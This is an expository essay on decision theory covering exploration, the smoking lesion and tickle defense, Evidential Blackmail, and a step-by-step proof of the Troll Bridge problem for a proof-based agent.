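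Selten stipulated that trembles are independent, so a tremble is not evidence about the player's character. A company that sees an unexpected entry does not conclude that the firm is irrational or that other players will also behave strangely. A tremble is like the gust of wind at the cliff in this respect. However, a player who watches a real opponent do something bizarre may have good reason to doubt that independence.

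Jessica Taylor applies a similar idea to evidential decision theory in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*. She noticed that the bad outcome in the five-and-ten problem is extremely unstable. An agent certain to take the $5 can believe anything about the result of taking the $10, but if it gives that action any positive probability, its conditional estimate is exactly right.

Taylor's agent consults an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions such as "is the probability of X given Y above or below one half?" X and Y may concern programs that consult the same oracle, including the agent itself. If Y has probability zero, any answer counts as accurate, so accuracy alone would allow the agent to take the $5. Taylor therefore requires the oracle to be the limit of a series of slightly inaccurate ones, each of which gives every possible set of answers with positive probability.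 An agent that consults one of these sometimes takes each bill, so the expected value conditional on each choice is defined, and it is higher for the $10. The limit preserves that ranking, and the agent takes the $10 with certainty. Taylor also proves that such an oracle exists for any finite set of programs.

Taylor later found a flaw, which she describes in the comments on her post. Suppose that one agent can either end the game with a payoff of 0 or pass control to a second agent, who then chooses between payoffs of 1/2 and 1. The second agent should choose 1. But in the slightly inaccurate cases, it would choose 1 only rarely, and the first agent may end the game on most of those occasions. If the first agent passes control on only a tenth of them, choosing 1 has a conditional value of 0.1, which is less than 1/2. The second agent therefore chooses 1/2, even though the first agent always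 passes control in the limit.

This is the brain-lesion problem again, with an inaccurate oracle instead of a lesion. It would not arise if the first agent's mistakes were independent trembles, unrelated to the second agent's choice. The first agent would then be equally likely to pass control whatever the second agent chose, and a payoff of 1 would always be worth twice as much as a payoff of 1/2. So whether an act's conditional value is sensible depends on which cases the act's probability comes from.

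| Method | Cases the agent uses to evaluate an act it will not take | Does it ever take the act? |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken rule | PA is inconsistent and the rule makes the agent act | No, if PA is consistent |
| Random exploration | The agent is exploring | Yes, occasionally |
| Trembling hand | The agent's hand slips, independently of everything else | No, except in the imagined approximations |
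| Conditional oracle | The oracle is slightly inaccurate | No, except in the imagined approximations |
| Intervention | Something outside the agent sets its action | No |

Intervention belongs in the table because it also describes an unusual case. Taylor notes that it never leaves an expected utility undefined, which is an advantage. But in a deterministic world, an agent that always takes the $10 could take the $5 only if a physical law failed, and that failure might change more than which bill the agent takes.

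### Newcomb's problem when nobody can foresee exploration

The agent's reason for acting matters in Newcomb's problem, though not in the five-and-ten problem. Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem repeatedly, and the predictor knows what the agent normally does but cannot foresee when it will explore. The predictor therefore fills the opaque box whenever the agent is in the habit of one-boxing.

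| The agent's habit | Opaque box | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | Full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 (when exploring) |
| Two-boxing | Empty | $0 (when exploring) | $1,000 |

Whatever the agent's habit, its experiments show that two-boxing pays $1,000 more. An agent that starts by one-boxing learns this and switches to two-boxing, and the predictor then leaves the box empty. From then on the agent gets $1,000 a round, whereas a settled habit of one-boxing would have paid $1,000,000.

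A cruder agent that only averaged its past winnings from each choice might notice that two-boxing had stopped paying well and go back to one-boxing. A logical inductor doesn't switch back, because it can forecast its own behavior as well as the predictor can, and so already has a good idea of what is in the box before it considers either choice. Its choice then gives it no further evidence about the contents, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. The agent conditions on its acts, as EDT recommends, but chooses as a causal decision theorist would.

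If the predictor could also foresee exploration, exploratory one-boxing would pay $1,000,000 and exploratory two-boxing $1,000, so the agent would learn to one-box. What the agent learns therefore depends on whether the predictor can foresee exploration, even if the agent explores very rarely.

A similar result holds for some of the learning algorithms that computer scientists use. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied reinforcement learners (programs that learn from rewards) that estimate the value of each action. They proved that in problems like Newcomb's, such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one in which every action the agent chooses is optimal given that it has that policy. One-boxing is not ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, because an agent with a policy of one-boxing faces a full box and would gain $1,000 by taking both.

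Philosophers who favor two-boxing can defend the agent's choice on the grounds that it faced an empty box and took the only money available. But even they should agree that the experiments do not measure what a settled habit of one-boxing would be worth. Abram Demski explains in *Predictable Exploration* that exploration shows what happens when an agent takes an act unpredictably, which can be very different from what happens when it takes the act reliably.

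Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difference with a job applicant who wants to be a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and will hire only people who would never steal. A theft from random exploration might be profitable, because the interviewer cannot foresee it or may dismiss it as a one-off, but an applicant with a policy of stealing would not get the job.

Demski finds two problems with the obvious repair, which is for the agent to explore on a schedule that others can predict. If the agent can predict the schedule too, it knows which act it will take, and the conditional values of the other acts may again be undefined or unreliable. If its opponents can predict the schedule, they may take advantage of the agent. In a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, an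 agent that predictably cooperates encourages its opponent to betray it.

For the first problem, Demski suggests that the agent choose using an earlier stage of its own logical inductor. The earlier stage cannot predict the exploration, while other agents that have computed for longer can. But it also has less information about everything else, and he has no principled way to decide how early it should be. To deal with exploitation, he would have the agent explore whole policies for responding to the other player instead of single actions. He admits that a shrewd opponent could still manipulate which policy the agent learns.

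### Is there a better way to learn about untried acts?

Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on these problems, accepts that conditioning on having walked off a cliff makes the brain lesion more probable, but defends conditional beliefs that an agent learns by exploring. The defense uses bandit problems, in which a gambler faces a row of levers with unknown payoffs and wants to find the best one. Nearly all successful methods sometimes pull a lever that looks worse than the best one so far. If the payoffs can be anything, pulling three levers gives no information about the fourth, so the gambler can only learn about it by pulling it.

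Diffractor adds the case of a lever that shocks only people who pull it as an experiment. Someone who has tried it twenty times and been shocked every time will conclude that it always gives a shock. She is wrong, but her conclusion fits her evidence, and she cannot see the mechanism. She could discover the truth only by pulling the lever for some other reason, and she has none. It seems unfair to call her irrational. Agents that explore can meet trolls that work like this lever, and they can be defended in the same way.

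The defense is strongest when nothing connects one act with another. In our world, a few simple rules cover many acts, so people can predict what would happen if they did things nobody has ever tried. The comment on *What would I do* concedes that it is logically possible for the universe to reward you for diving into a sewer, and that you would never find out. But if the universe appears to run by simple rules, an agent can often do without exploration.

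This is fortunate, because exploration can be very dangerous. *Musings on Exploration* lists three acts that nobody should try at random: launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when close to the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. If an agent takes a fatal act with probability 0.001 at every decision, its chance of surviving 1,000 decisions is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. After 5,000 decisions it is below 1 per cent. Even if exploration becomes rarer over time, an agent that has to try every act infinitely often will eventually take the fatal one.

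Exploration also works badly for plans with many steps. If an agent makes ten choices in a row between two options, and each choice independently goes against its habit with probability 0.01, the chance that all ten do is one in 10²⁰. The agent will almost certainly never see what that plan leads to, and estimating the result again means dividing by a tiny probability.

*Musings on Exploration* recommends that an agent try an unfamiliar act only when it expects the information to be worth the downsides and does not expect irreversible harm. The agent can often learn about a dangerous act from safer evidence, such as small-scale tests, and it can defer to a human when it suspects a trap. AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment, likewise explores only for the sake of information. But if AIXI starts out assigning high probability to a world where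 any departure from a certain routine leads to permanent misery, it will follow the routine forever and never test the belief.

The post also predicts that a capable agent would remove random exploration from its own program because exploring risks catastrophe. A commenter counters that an agent that recognized how useful exploration was would keep it. The commenter argues that the agent would keep the chicken rule too, since deleting it would leave the agent unable to reason about the acts it does not take.

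## The smoking lesion and the agent who knows her own reasons

In the best-known case of an act that is evidence of a lesion, smoking does not cause lung cancer. A lesion causes the cancer, and separately it gives people a desire to smoke, so smokers get cancer more often than other people do. An agent who would enjoy smoking a little, and who dreads cancer, does not know whether she has the lesion. Should she smoke? Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, calls his version "Big Tobacco's Dream", because tobacco companies once hoped that a genetic condition would explain the whole correlation. (In reality, smoking does cause cancer.)

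Smoking is common, unlike stepping off a cliff, and the lesion does not make anyone act strangely. A smoker with the lesion smokes because she wants to.

Suppose that one person in five has the lesion. People with it smoke with probability 0.9 and people without it with probability 0.1. Smoking adds 1 unit of utility, and cancer, which occurs in exactly those with the lesion, subtracts 100. The probabilities are the same as in the barometer example, with the lesion in place of the storm and smoking in place of the low needle.

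| | Probability of the lesion | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning, smokes | 0.69 | −68.2 |
| Conditioning, abstains | 0.03 | −2.7 |
| Intervening, smokes | 0.2 | −19 |
| Intervening, abstains | 0.2 | −20 |

An agent who conditions on her action abstains from smoking. She gives up a small pleasure but gets no protection, since she either already has the lesion or does not. Philosophers are divided on Newcomb's problem, but almost all agree that she ought to smoke, so the case looks like a clear counterexample to EDT.

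### The tickle defense

The standard evidentialist reply is that EDT does not in fact tell her to abstain. Ellery Eells developed the best-known version in a 1982 book. Philosophers call it the tickle defense, after the felt urge, or "tickle", for a cigarette. It runs as follows:

1. The lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, and in no other way.
2. The agent notices whether she has the craving before she decides.
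3. Among people who have the craving, smokers are no more likely than abstainers to have the lesion. The same is true among people who don't have it.
4. So once she has taken her craving into account, smoking is no further evidence of the lesion, and she may as well enjoy it.

We can add a craving to the figures above. Of 900 people, 180 have the lesion. Suppose that 170 of those 180 have the craving, and so do 40 of the 720 people without the lesion. The probability of smoking is 0.95 for people with the craving and 0.05 for people without it, whether or not they have the lesion. The overall rates of smoking are then the same as before, 0.9 with the lesion and 0.1 without it.

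| | With the lesion | Without it | Probability of the lesion | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | 170 | 40 | 0.81 | −80.0 | −81.0 |
| No craving | 10 | 680 | 0.014 | −0.4 | −1.4 |

An agent who notices a craving has already received very bad news, and abstaining won't change it. In both rows smoking is better by 1 unit, so EDT now agrees with CDT. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend, 2022) describes the defense as conditioning on a confounder, a variable that accounts for a misleading correlation between an act and an outcome. The craving lies on the path from the lesion to the smoking, so holding it fixed has the same effect as holding the lesion fixed.

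### Lesions that bypass the craving

The defense can fail if the lesion also causes smoking in some way other than through the craving, even a minor one. Suppose that the 10 people who have the lesion but no craving all smoke anyway, by reflex. The 680 healthy people without a craving still smoke 5 per cent of the time, which makes 34 smokers. If an agent who feels no craving learned that she had smoked, her chance of having the lesion would be 10 in 44. An agent who conditions on her action therefore values smoking at about −21.7 and abstaining at 0, so she abstains.

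Bas van Fraassen suggested a case of this kind, in which the gene affects whether an intention to smoke leads to actual smoking. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, replies that such an agent really chooses whether to *try* to smoke, not whether to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the gene. The same reply worked for Eve in the cosmic ray case, and it has the same weakness here, because it fails if the lesion changes what the agent tries to do.

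So the tickle defense covers the cliff only if the lesion works through something the hiker can notice. If it gives people an urge to jump, a hiker who feels no such urge can take that into account, and supposing that she steps off tells her nothing more about her brain. If it makes people step off with no warning, she has nothing to notice. On the forked path, a lesion without warning can still put a healthy hiker off the better branch. (Troll Bridge has a similar structure, with a flaw in the agent's own logic instead of a lesion.)

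The agent may also need to know how strong her craving is, not just that she has one. Suppose that all 170 people with both the lesion and the craving have a strong craving and give in to it, while the 40 healthy people with the craving have a mild one and half of them resist. An agent who notices only that she has some craving would then have a 170 in 190 chance of the lesion if she smoked and no chance of it if she abstained. Smoking would be worth about −88.5 to her and abstaining 0. The defense therefore requires her to notice everything about her motives that the lesion affects and that influences whether she smokes.

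### Must a rational agent know what she wants?

Ahmed, following Paul Horwich, suggests that an agent who did not know her own beliefs and desires could not apply decision theory. Schwarz rejects this in his review of the chapter, *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*. Decision theory requires an agent to choose the act that maximizes expected utility given her actual beliefs and desires, and she could always do this without being able to report any of them. Such ignorance is not far-fetched, since many popular psychological theories hold that people often act on desires they are unaware of.

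Ahmed also suggests that deliberation itself could supply the missing knowledge. As the agent becomes confident that she will smoke, she learns about her desire. Schwarz answers that this knowledge comes too late. While she is only fairly confident, smoking would still be bad news. It stops being news only once she is certain, and by then she has already made up her mind and the expected utility of abstaining is undefined.

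A third argument from Ahmed tries to avoid assuming full self-knowledge. Suppose the agent knows that smoking is worse news than abstaining, and that if she abstains, it will be for this reason. She would then learn from abstaining only that she tends to follow EDT, which is no evidence about her genes. So smoking isn't worse news than abstaining, which contradicts the supposition.

Schwarz responds with a more detailed version of the case, which he calls Smoking Lesion 2. The gene causes cancer and a desire to smoke so overwhelming that people who have it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. People without the gene have at most a weak desire to smoke. The agent does not have the gene, but she can't tell this by introspection. Everyone with the gene smokes, so abstaining would prove that she doesn't have it. Suppose one person in five has the gene. If she evaluates her options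 by conditioning on them, abstaining is worth 0 to her and smoking is worth −19 at best.

Ahmed's argument does not apply here, because the agent doesn't know her own preferences and so doesn't know which act is worse news by them. Another advantage over the original smoking lesion is that the correlation would persist even if everybody followed EDT, since people with the gene smoke because smoking is best by their own standards.

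### Robots that cannot observe their own preferences

Abram Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* makes this kind of self-ignorance precise. (A steelman is the strongest version of someone else's argument.) He considers the original problem ill-posed because it assumes that people with the lesion smoke more, which would not be true of people who followed EDT.

In his version, a factory has built equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoke-lovers gain 10 units from smoking, while the others lose 1 unit, the cost of getting something to smoke. Every robot loses 100 units if it is destroyed. A hunter uses a list of serial numbers, which the robots cannot see, to destroy all the smoke-lovers and no other robots, whether or not they smoke. Each robot has one module that holds its beliefs and another that uses its utility function to calculate the value of each act. The belief module cannot access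 the utility function or watch the calculation, so the robot feels no tickle and can learn what it likes only from what it does.

Suppose the robots follow EDT and explore with a small probability ε. Robots that dislike smoking smoke only when they explore. If smoke-lovers also smoked only when exploring, smoking would be no evidence of being on the hunter's list, so they would start smoking for pleasure. If they all smoked, nearly every smoker would be on the list, so they would stop. They settle at a rate in between, which a commenter on the post calculated. With equal numbers of each kind, smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 times as often as the others. Three out of five smokers are then smoke-lovers, so for a smoke-lover smoking is worth 10 − 60 = −50, about the same as abstaining.

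If ε is 1 per cent, smoke-lovers abstain 98.5 per cent of the time. They lose 10 units each time, and the hunter destroys them anyway. Smoke-lovers that follow CDT always smoke.

Demski argues that, in general, an agent that could condition on every input to its decision would get the same answer from EDT and CDT. Real agents can't do this, but cutting the arrows into the act, as CDT does, removes the correlations that full self-knowledge would have screened off. But he admits that his robots are badly designed and that the right lesson may be to build agents that know their own preferences.

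#### An objection with different payoffs

Another commenter showed that the same ignorance can hurt a causal agent. Suppose the robots no longer care whether the hunter destroys them. A smoke-lover gains 10 units of pleasure from smoking but later falls sick and loses 100, unless the hunter destroys it first. The other robots lose 100 by smoking, whatever the hunter does. Abstaining is worth 0 to all of them. The hunter will destroy every smoke-lover before it can fall sick, so every smoke-lover would do best to smoke.

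A smoke-lover that follows EDT gets this right. Only smoke-lovers ever have a reason to smoke, so its own smoking would show that it is on the list, and smoking is worth 10. A smoke-lover that follows CDT uses the prior probability of one half:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40

It therefore abstains and misses the 10 units.

The commenter traces the trouble in both cases to a mismatch in the formula. A smoke-lover gives some weight to the possibility that it is not a smoke-lover, but it scores the outcome in that case with a smoke-lover's utilities. If it used the utilities it would have in that case, both kinds of robot would calculate the same values, and nobody could tell them apart by their choices. But with this change and Demski's original payoffs, smoking would be worth −45.5 and abstaining −50, so even the robots that dislike smoking would smoke.

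A third commenter defends the causal robot with a story about a magic sword that helps good people do heroic things and curses evil people with lifelong itching. If half the people in a society are evil and someone there has no idea whether she is good, she seems wise to leave the sword alone. She might notice a warm feeling at the thought of wielding it and infer that she is good, but that feeling is a tickle, which the robots lack.

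I find the sword persuasive as a defense of what the causal robot does with the beliefs it has.

The robot's beliefs still leave out something its calculation depends on, and with suitable payoffs that omission can make either theory look bad. Demski's case is therefore better evidence that self-ignorance harms an agent than that CDT is superior.

### Conditioning on an intervention

Some philosophers keep the evidential formula and change what the agent conditions on. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argue that the dispute depends on whether she conditions on an event or on an action that brings the event about. Hitchcock, in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, develops their proposal with causal graphs.

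Stern applies this to smoking by adding a node to the graph for the agent's intervention, with a single arrow from it to smoking. The intervention settles whether she smokes, and nothing else in the graph influences the intervention. A standard assumption about causal graphs, the Causal Markov Condition, implies that two variables are independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or the agent has already learned about something they both affect. None of these holds for the lesion and the intervention, so the probability of the lesion given that she intervenes to smoke is still 0.2. The evidential formula then gives −19 for smoking and −20 for abstaining.

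On this account, EDT and CDT share a principle of choice but disagree about whether the agent's act is an intervention. If the lesion influences nearly everyone who has it, she has no obvious reason to think that her act is one. Stern's *The Chances of Choices* raises the same difficulty for Newcomb's problem and gives a possible answer. Perhaps a choice is genuine only if it is independent of the other factors in the graph, and the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. If so, an agent should choose as if she were intervening, even if she doubts that she is.

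Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, objects that a robot's program may fully determine its choice, so that no intervention is available to it, yet it still has to decide. He adds that the technical definition of an intervention covers events nobody would call a choice. For example, random electrical fluctuations in an agent's muscles are independent of her dispositions and can make her act. On the cliff path, a spasm that threw the hiker's leg over the edge would count as an intervention, although she did not do anything.

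A further difficulty arises when the agent is unsure of the chances, and Schwarz, building on Stern's earlier work, gives the numbers. Suppose she is evenly divided between two hypotheses. On one, the chance that she intervenes to smoke is 0.9 and so is the chance of cancer. On the other, both chances are 0.1. The two events are independent on either hypothesis. But if she learned that she had intervened to smoke, she would become 90 per cent confident of the first hypothesis, and her probability of cancer would rise from 0.5 to

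0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

So conditioning on an intervention can bring back the misleading evidence that the intervention was meant to remove. Lewis and Skyrms avoid this by weighting each hypothesis by the agent's present confidence in it. Stern explores a different remedy, requiring that the chances not favor any of her options before she chooses. Her intervention would then have the same chance on both hypotheses and would give her no evidence about which is true. He leaves open whether choices meet this requirement.

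#### Evidence about a common effect

The exception for things the agent has already learned also matters. Stern imagines a planet where two genes each make people short. One also makes them more likely to smoke, and the other more likely to get lung cancer. Muggsy knows he is short, and he dislikes smoking. If he abstains, he is less likely to have the smoking gene, so the cancer gene becomes a more likely explanation of his height. Conditioning therefore gives him a reason to smoke, although the two genes have no common cause. Treating his act as an intervention removes that reason.

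It doesn't help when the agent has learned about an effect of the act itself. In another of Stern's cases, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking can cause low birth weight, and so can a genetic condition that is more dangerous to the baby. If she smokes, that would explain the low weight and so be evidence against the condition, but it would not protect the baby. Her smoking would be evidence even if it were an intervention, because she already knows about an effect that it shares with the condition.

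### Evidential Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein offer a case that they think lies beyond Eells's defense. An artificial agent trades on the stock market. Rumors are circulating about the CEO of a company it has invested in, and it assigns a probability of 0.4 per cent to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher has the agent's source code, can predict its behavior perfectly and has found out whether there is a scandal. He sends the agent a message demanding $100 million if exactly one of the following is true:

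- there is a scandal, or
- the agent will pay when it gets the message.

The message explains this rule but does not reveal which of the two is true.

Suppose the message arrives. If the agent pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. An agent that conditions on its action therefore pays, but paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. An agent that intervenes on its action gives the scandal the same probability whether it pays or refuses, so refusing is always $100 million better.

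The cost is clearest before any message arrives:

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | Message, loses $100 million | No message, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Agent that would refuse | No message, loses nothing | Message, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

Both agents suffer equally many scandals. The one that pays attracts the researcher's demand in nearly all the cases where nothing is wrong.

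Self-knowledge does not help here because the researcher predicts the agent's final act, including any change of mind. The message is a common effect of the scandal and the prediction, much as Muggsy's height was a common effect of two genes, so once the agent has seen it, whether the agent pays is evidence about the scandal. In the smoking case, once the agent noticed a craving, smoking was no longer evidence of the lesion, because the lesion worked through the craving. In this case, noticing an inclination to refuse does not stop the act from being evidence as long as the agent might still pay. Only certainty about what it will do would, and then the other act has probability zero. An agent that uses the chicken rule to keep itself uncertain cannot reach that certainty.

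Demski points out that an evidential agent can avoid the problem by choosing its policy in advance. Before the message arrives, conditioning on a policy of refusing gives an expected loss of $0.6 million, so EDT itself recommends that policy. This does not help his robots, because there is no earlier time when they know less and could choose a policy.

### Managing the news

David Lewis made the general complaint in 1981, charging EDT with "an irrational policy of managing the news" and saying that it "commends the ostrich as rational". According to Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, the complaint is that EDT favors acts that give good news about the world even when they make the world worse.

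Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think Lewis was right but relied on the wrong example, Newcomb's problem. Functional decision theory also recommends taking one box, but not for the sake of good news. They think Evidential Blackmail, which they call XOR Blackmail, supports the charge better, and they add a case of their own that needs no unusual predictor.

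In their case, John's captors toss a fair coin. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. He then goes through two rounds, and in each a light flashes either red or green. The probability of red is 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light to flash red in any later round. His captors erase his memory after each round, and he is certain that he always decides the same way on seeing red. He now sees a red light and does not know which round it is.

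If he doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 0.9. If he does, he may be in a second round in which the device was bound to show red, so the light is weaker evidence of tails. His probability of torture is then between 0.5 and 0.9 (about 0.87 if he considered the two rounds equally likely before he saw the light). He cares far more about torture than about a dollar, so under EDT he should pay, even though all he gets for it is a less informative light. Under CDT and functional decision theory, he should keep the dollar.

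The result depends on a disputed view about how people should reason when they don't know where they are in time. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that on a rival view, John learns from seeing red now only that he sees red at least once. Paying would then not lower his probability of torture, so EDT would not recommend it.

### When there is no confounder

Vassend argues that there are problems with conditioning even when no lesion, predictor or other hidden factor connects the act with the outcome. His example is a computer that works well but sometimes freezes. Its owner, who knows nothing about repairs, thinks that leaving it alone will not affect how likely it is to work, and that any attempt to fix it will make it less likely to work. She should therefore leave it alone.

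A simple machine shows how both of her beliefs can be true. It has a switch and a hidden part, each with two positions, and it works only when they match. The hidden part is in each position half the time. Left alone, the switch follows the hidden part nine times in ten, so the machine works with probability 0.9. If she forces the switch into either position, she breaks the connection, and the machine works with probability 0.5. On a causal graph, leaving the machine alone means cutting no arrows, so the probability stays at 0.9.

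Conditioning cannot represent both beliefs in the same way. Her overall probability that the machine works is an average of its probabilities given each of her possible acts, weighted by how likely she is to perform each one. If the probability given that she leaves it alone equals this average, the probabilities given her other acts can't all be lower, unless she is certain not to perform them. The usual evidentialist remedy is to condition on a confounder, but this case has none.

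An evidentialist can give up the first belief and say that leaving the computer alone makes it slightly *more* likely to work. Suppose it freezes about once every three weeks, so that it gets through a week without freezing with probability 2/3. If there is a 10 per cent chance that she will attempt a repair, and a repair would lower that probability to 1/3, her overall probability is

0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.63

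Leaving it alone then raises the probability from 0.63 to 0.67, and she still makes the right choice.

Vassend objects that, on this reply, the agent can no longer set her overall probability of a freeze by the computer's record, because she must first estimate how likely she is to interfere. That seems a minor drawback. The record comes from weeks in which nobody tried to repair the computer, so it is natural to use it for the probability of a freeze given that she leaves the computer alone.

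He also considers an evidentialist who adds her act to the graph and uses causal reasoning to work out the conditional probabilities. This gives the right figures, but he thinks it concedes the dispute. If causal reasoning may supply the conditional probabilities, an evidentialist could simply set the probability of cancer given smoking equal to its probability under an intervention, and she would never have needed the tickle defense. His example leaves evidentialists needing to explain where their conditional probabilities come from, but it does not show EDT choosing the wrong act, as the smoking lesion was supposed to.

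## Troll Bridge: the proof that crossing must end badly

An agent wants to get to the other side of a stream that has a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge with the agent on it if and only if the agent crosses it "for a dumb reason", such as faulty logic. The agent can also wade, which is worse than crossing the bridge safely but better than being blown up.

In the formal version, the agent chooses by searching for proofs in PA, and a crossing counts as dumb if PA is inconsistent, meaning that it proves a contradiction. The payoffs are:

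| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses the bridge | +10 | −10 |
| Stays off the bridge | 0 | 0 |

In *Troll Bridge* (2019), Demski gives the standard account of the problem. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, who had already published the essential example in abstract form, and thinks someone named Tsvi added the troll.

Almost all mathematicians believe that PA is consistent, in which case the bridge is safe. The agent still doesn't cross, and it proves that the bridge would blow up if it did. Unlike the hiker at the fork, who had statistics about other hikers, this agent knows of nobody who has ever crossed and reaches its conclusion by logic alone.

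### What PA can prove about its own proofs

The axioms of PA describe zero, adding one, addition, multiplication and induction (the principle that a property holds of every number if it holds of zero and, whenever it holds of a number, also holds of the next). Kurt Gödel found a way to encode formulas and proofs as numbers, so that "PA proves φ" becomes the claim that some number has a certain arithmetical property. Logicians write this claim as □φ. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes □φ from our own statement, made from outside PA, that PA proves φ. A proof in PA can use □φ as a step.

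The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, so □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent. The formula φ → ψ is the material conditional "if φ, then ψ", and ¬φ means "not φ".

If PA's axioms are true, then whatever PA proves is true. One might therefore expect PA to prove □φ → φ, "if φ is provable, then φ", for every sentence φ. Löb's theorem, which produced the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, limits this severely:

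If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

So PA can prove that φ is true if provable only when it can prove φ itself. Levine points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ means that PA is consistent, so if PA proves its own consistency, it also proves a contradiction.

The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* proves Gödel's result more directly. Gödel constructed a sentence G equivalent to "G has no proof". A theory like PA can prove that if it is consistent, then G has no proof. If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove that G has no proof, and therefore prove G. But no consistent theory of this kind proves G.

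We can also derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's. Suppose that PA proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to PA as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬□φ, the statement that PA does not prove φ. PA fails to prove φ exactly when adding ¬φ causes no contradiction, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it is therefore inconsistent. So ¬φ contradicts PA, and PA proves φ.

Levine illustrates Löb's theorem with a program called FairBot, from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) by Barász, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues. FairBot plays a prisoner's dilemma against another program whose code it can read. It cooperates if and only if it finds a proof in PA that the other program will cooperate with it.

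Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first find a proof that the other cooperates. Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If PA proves φ, each FairBot eventually finds the proof it needs and cooperates, which makes φ true. PA proves this implication, □φ → φ, from the code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, so both FairBots cooperate.

The argument first showed only what would happen if a proof existed, and Löb's theorem turned that into an actual proof. This helps FairBot but not the agent at the bridge, because the statement proved in the agent's case is that crossing leads to an explosion.

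### The agent's instructions

Let C be the sentence "the agent crosses" and let U be the agent's utility. The agent knows its own program and the troll's rule, and it follows these instructions in order:

1. If PA proves C → U = 10, cross.
2. Otherwise, if PA proves ¬C → U = 10, stay off.
3. Otherwise, if PA proves C → U = 0, cross.
4. Otherwise, if PA proves ¬C → U = 0, stay off.
5. Otherwise, stay off.

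The agent takes the act for which it can prove the highest utility. This is an idealization, because the agent must be able to tell whether any proof exists, however long, and the troll must be able to tell whether PA is consistent, and no real program could do either.

The first instruction works as a chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent would not cross, it would also prove C → U = 10, because an "if" sentence with a false first part is true. The agent would then cross. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove that the agent would not cross, and this protects the agent from the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem.

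If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including C → U = 10, and the agent would cross at the first instruction. The troll punishes a crossing made for this reason.

### The proof, step by step

The whole of the following argument, up to step 9, takes place inside PA.

1. **First assumption.** Suppose that PA proves that crossing leads to −10, or in symbols □(C → U = −10).
2. **Second assumption.** Suppose that the agent crosses.
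3. The agent crosses only under instruction 1 or instruction 3. So PA proves either C → U = 10 or C → U = 0.
4. By the first assumption, PA also proves C → U = −10. The utility cannot have two values at once, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
5. PA then proves that the agent does cross. A proof of ¬C yields a proof of C → U = 10, and PA can verify both that this proof exists and that the agent crosses if it exists.
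6. So PA proves both C and ¬C, which makes it inconsistent.
7. The agent is crossing while PA is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and U = −10.
8. Steps 3 to 7 derived U = −10 from the second assumption. Dropping that assumption leaves C → U = −10.
9. Dropping the first assumption as well leaves □(C → U = −10) → (C → U = −10).
10. **Löb's theorem.** Step 9 has the form □φ → φ, where φ is the sentence C → U = −10, and no assumption remains in force. So PA proves C → U = −10.

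None of the agent's instructions mention −10, but this result still keeps it from crossing. If PA also proved C → U = 10 or C → U = 0, PA would be inconsistent, by steps 4 to 6. So as long as PA is consistent, the agent finds neither proof. It does find a proof that staying off the bridge brings 0, which follows directly from the payoffs, so it stays off.

The sentence C → U = −10 is true because the agent does not cross, so PA can prove it and still be consistent.

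Demski presents the argument more briefly, going straight from step 3 to the inconsistency of PA. A commenter supplied the reasoning in steps 4 and 5. Demski also makes the two assumptions in the opposite order and applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. A commenter named Stuart pointed out that this is not valid in general, because we cannot infer A → B from A → (□B → B). If we could, then taking B to be ⊥ and A to be □⊥ → ⊥ would make the first formula trivially true, and we could infer the second, which means that PA is inconsistent.

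The gap is easy to close here. The sentence Demski wants to prove already begins with "if the agent crosses", so we can drop the assumption of crossing before applying the theorem, as in step 8, without weakening the result.

### Staying off the bridge and expecting an explosion

Of the two things that may seem wrong with this agent, Demski objects to one but accepts the other, that it stays off the bridge. To cross for a good reason, the agent would need to prove that crossing brings 10. That depends on PA being consistent, which PA cannot prove if it is consistent. An agent that acts only on proofs cannot take a small risk for a large reward. Even if it had proved nothing about the result of crossing, it would have stayed off under instruction 4.

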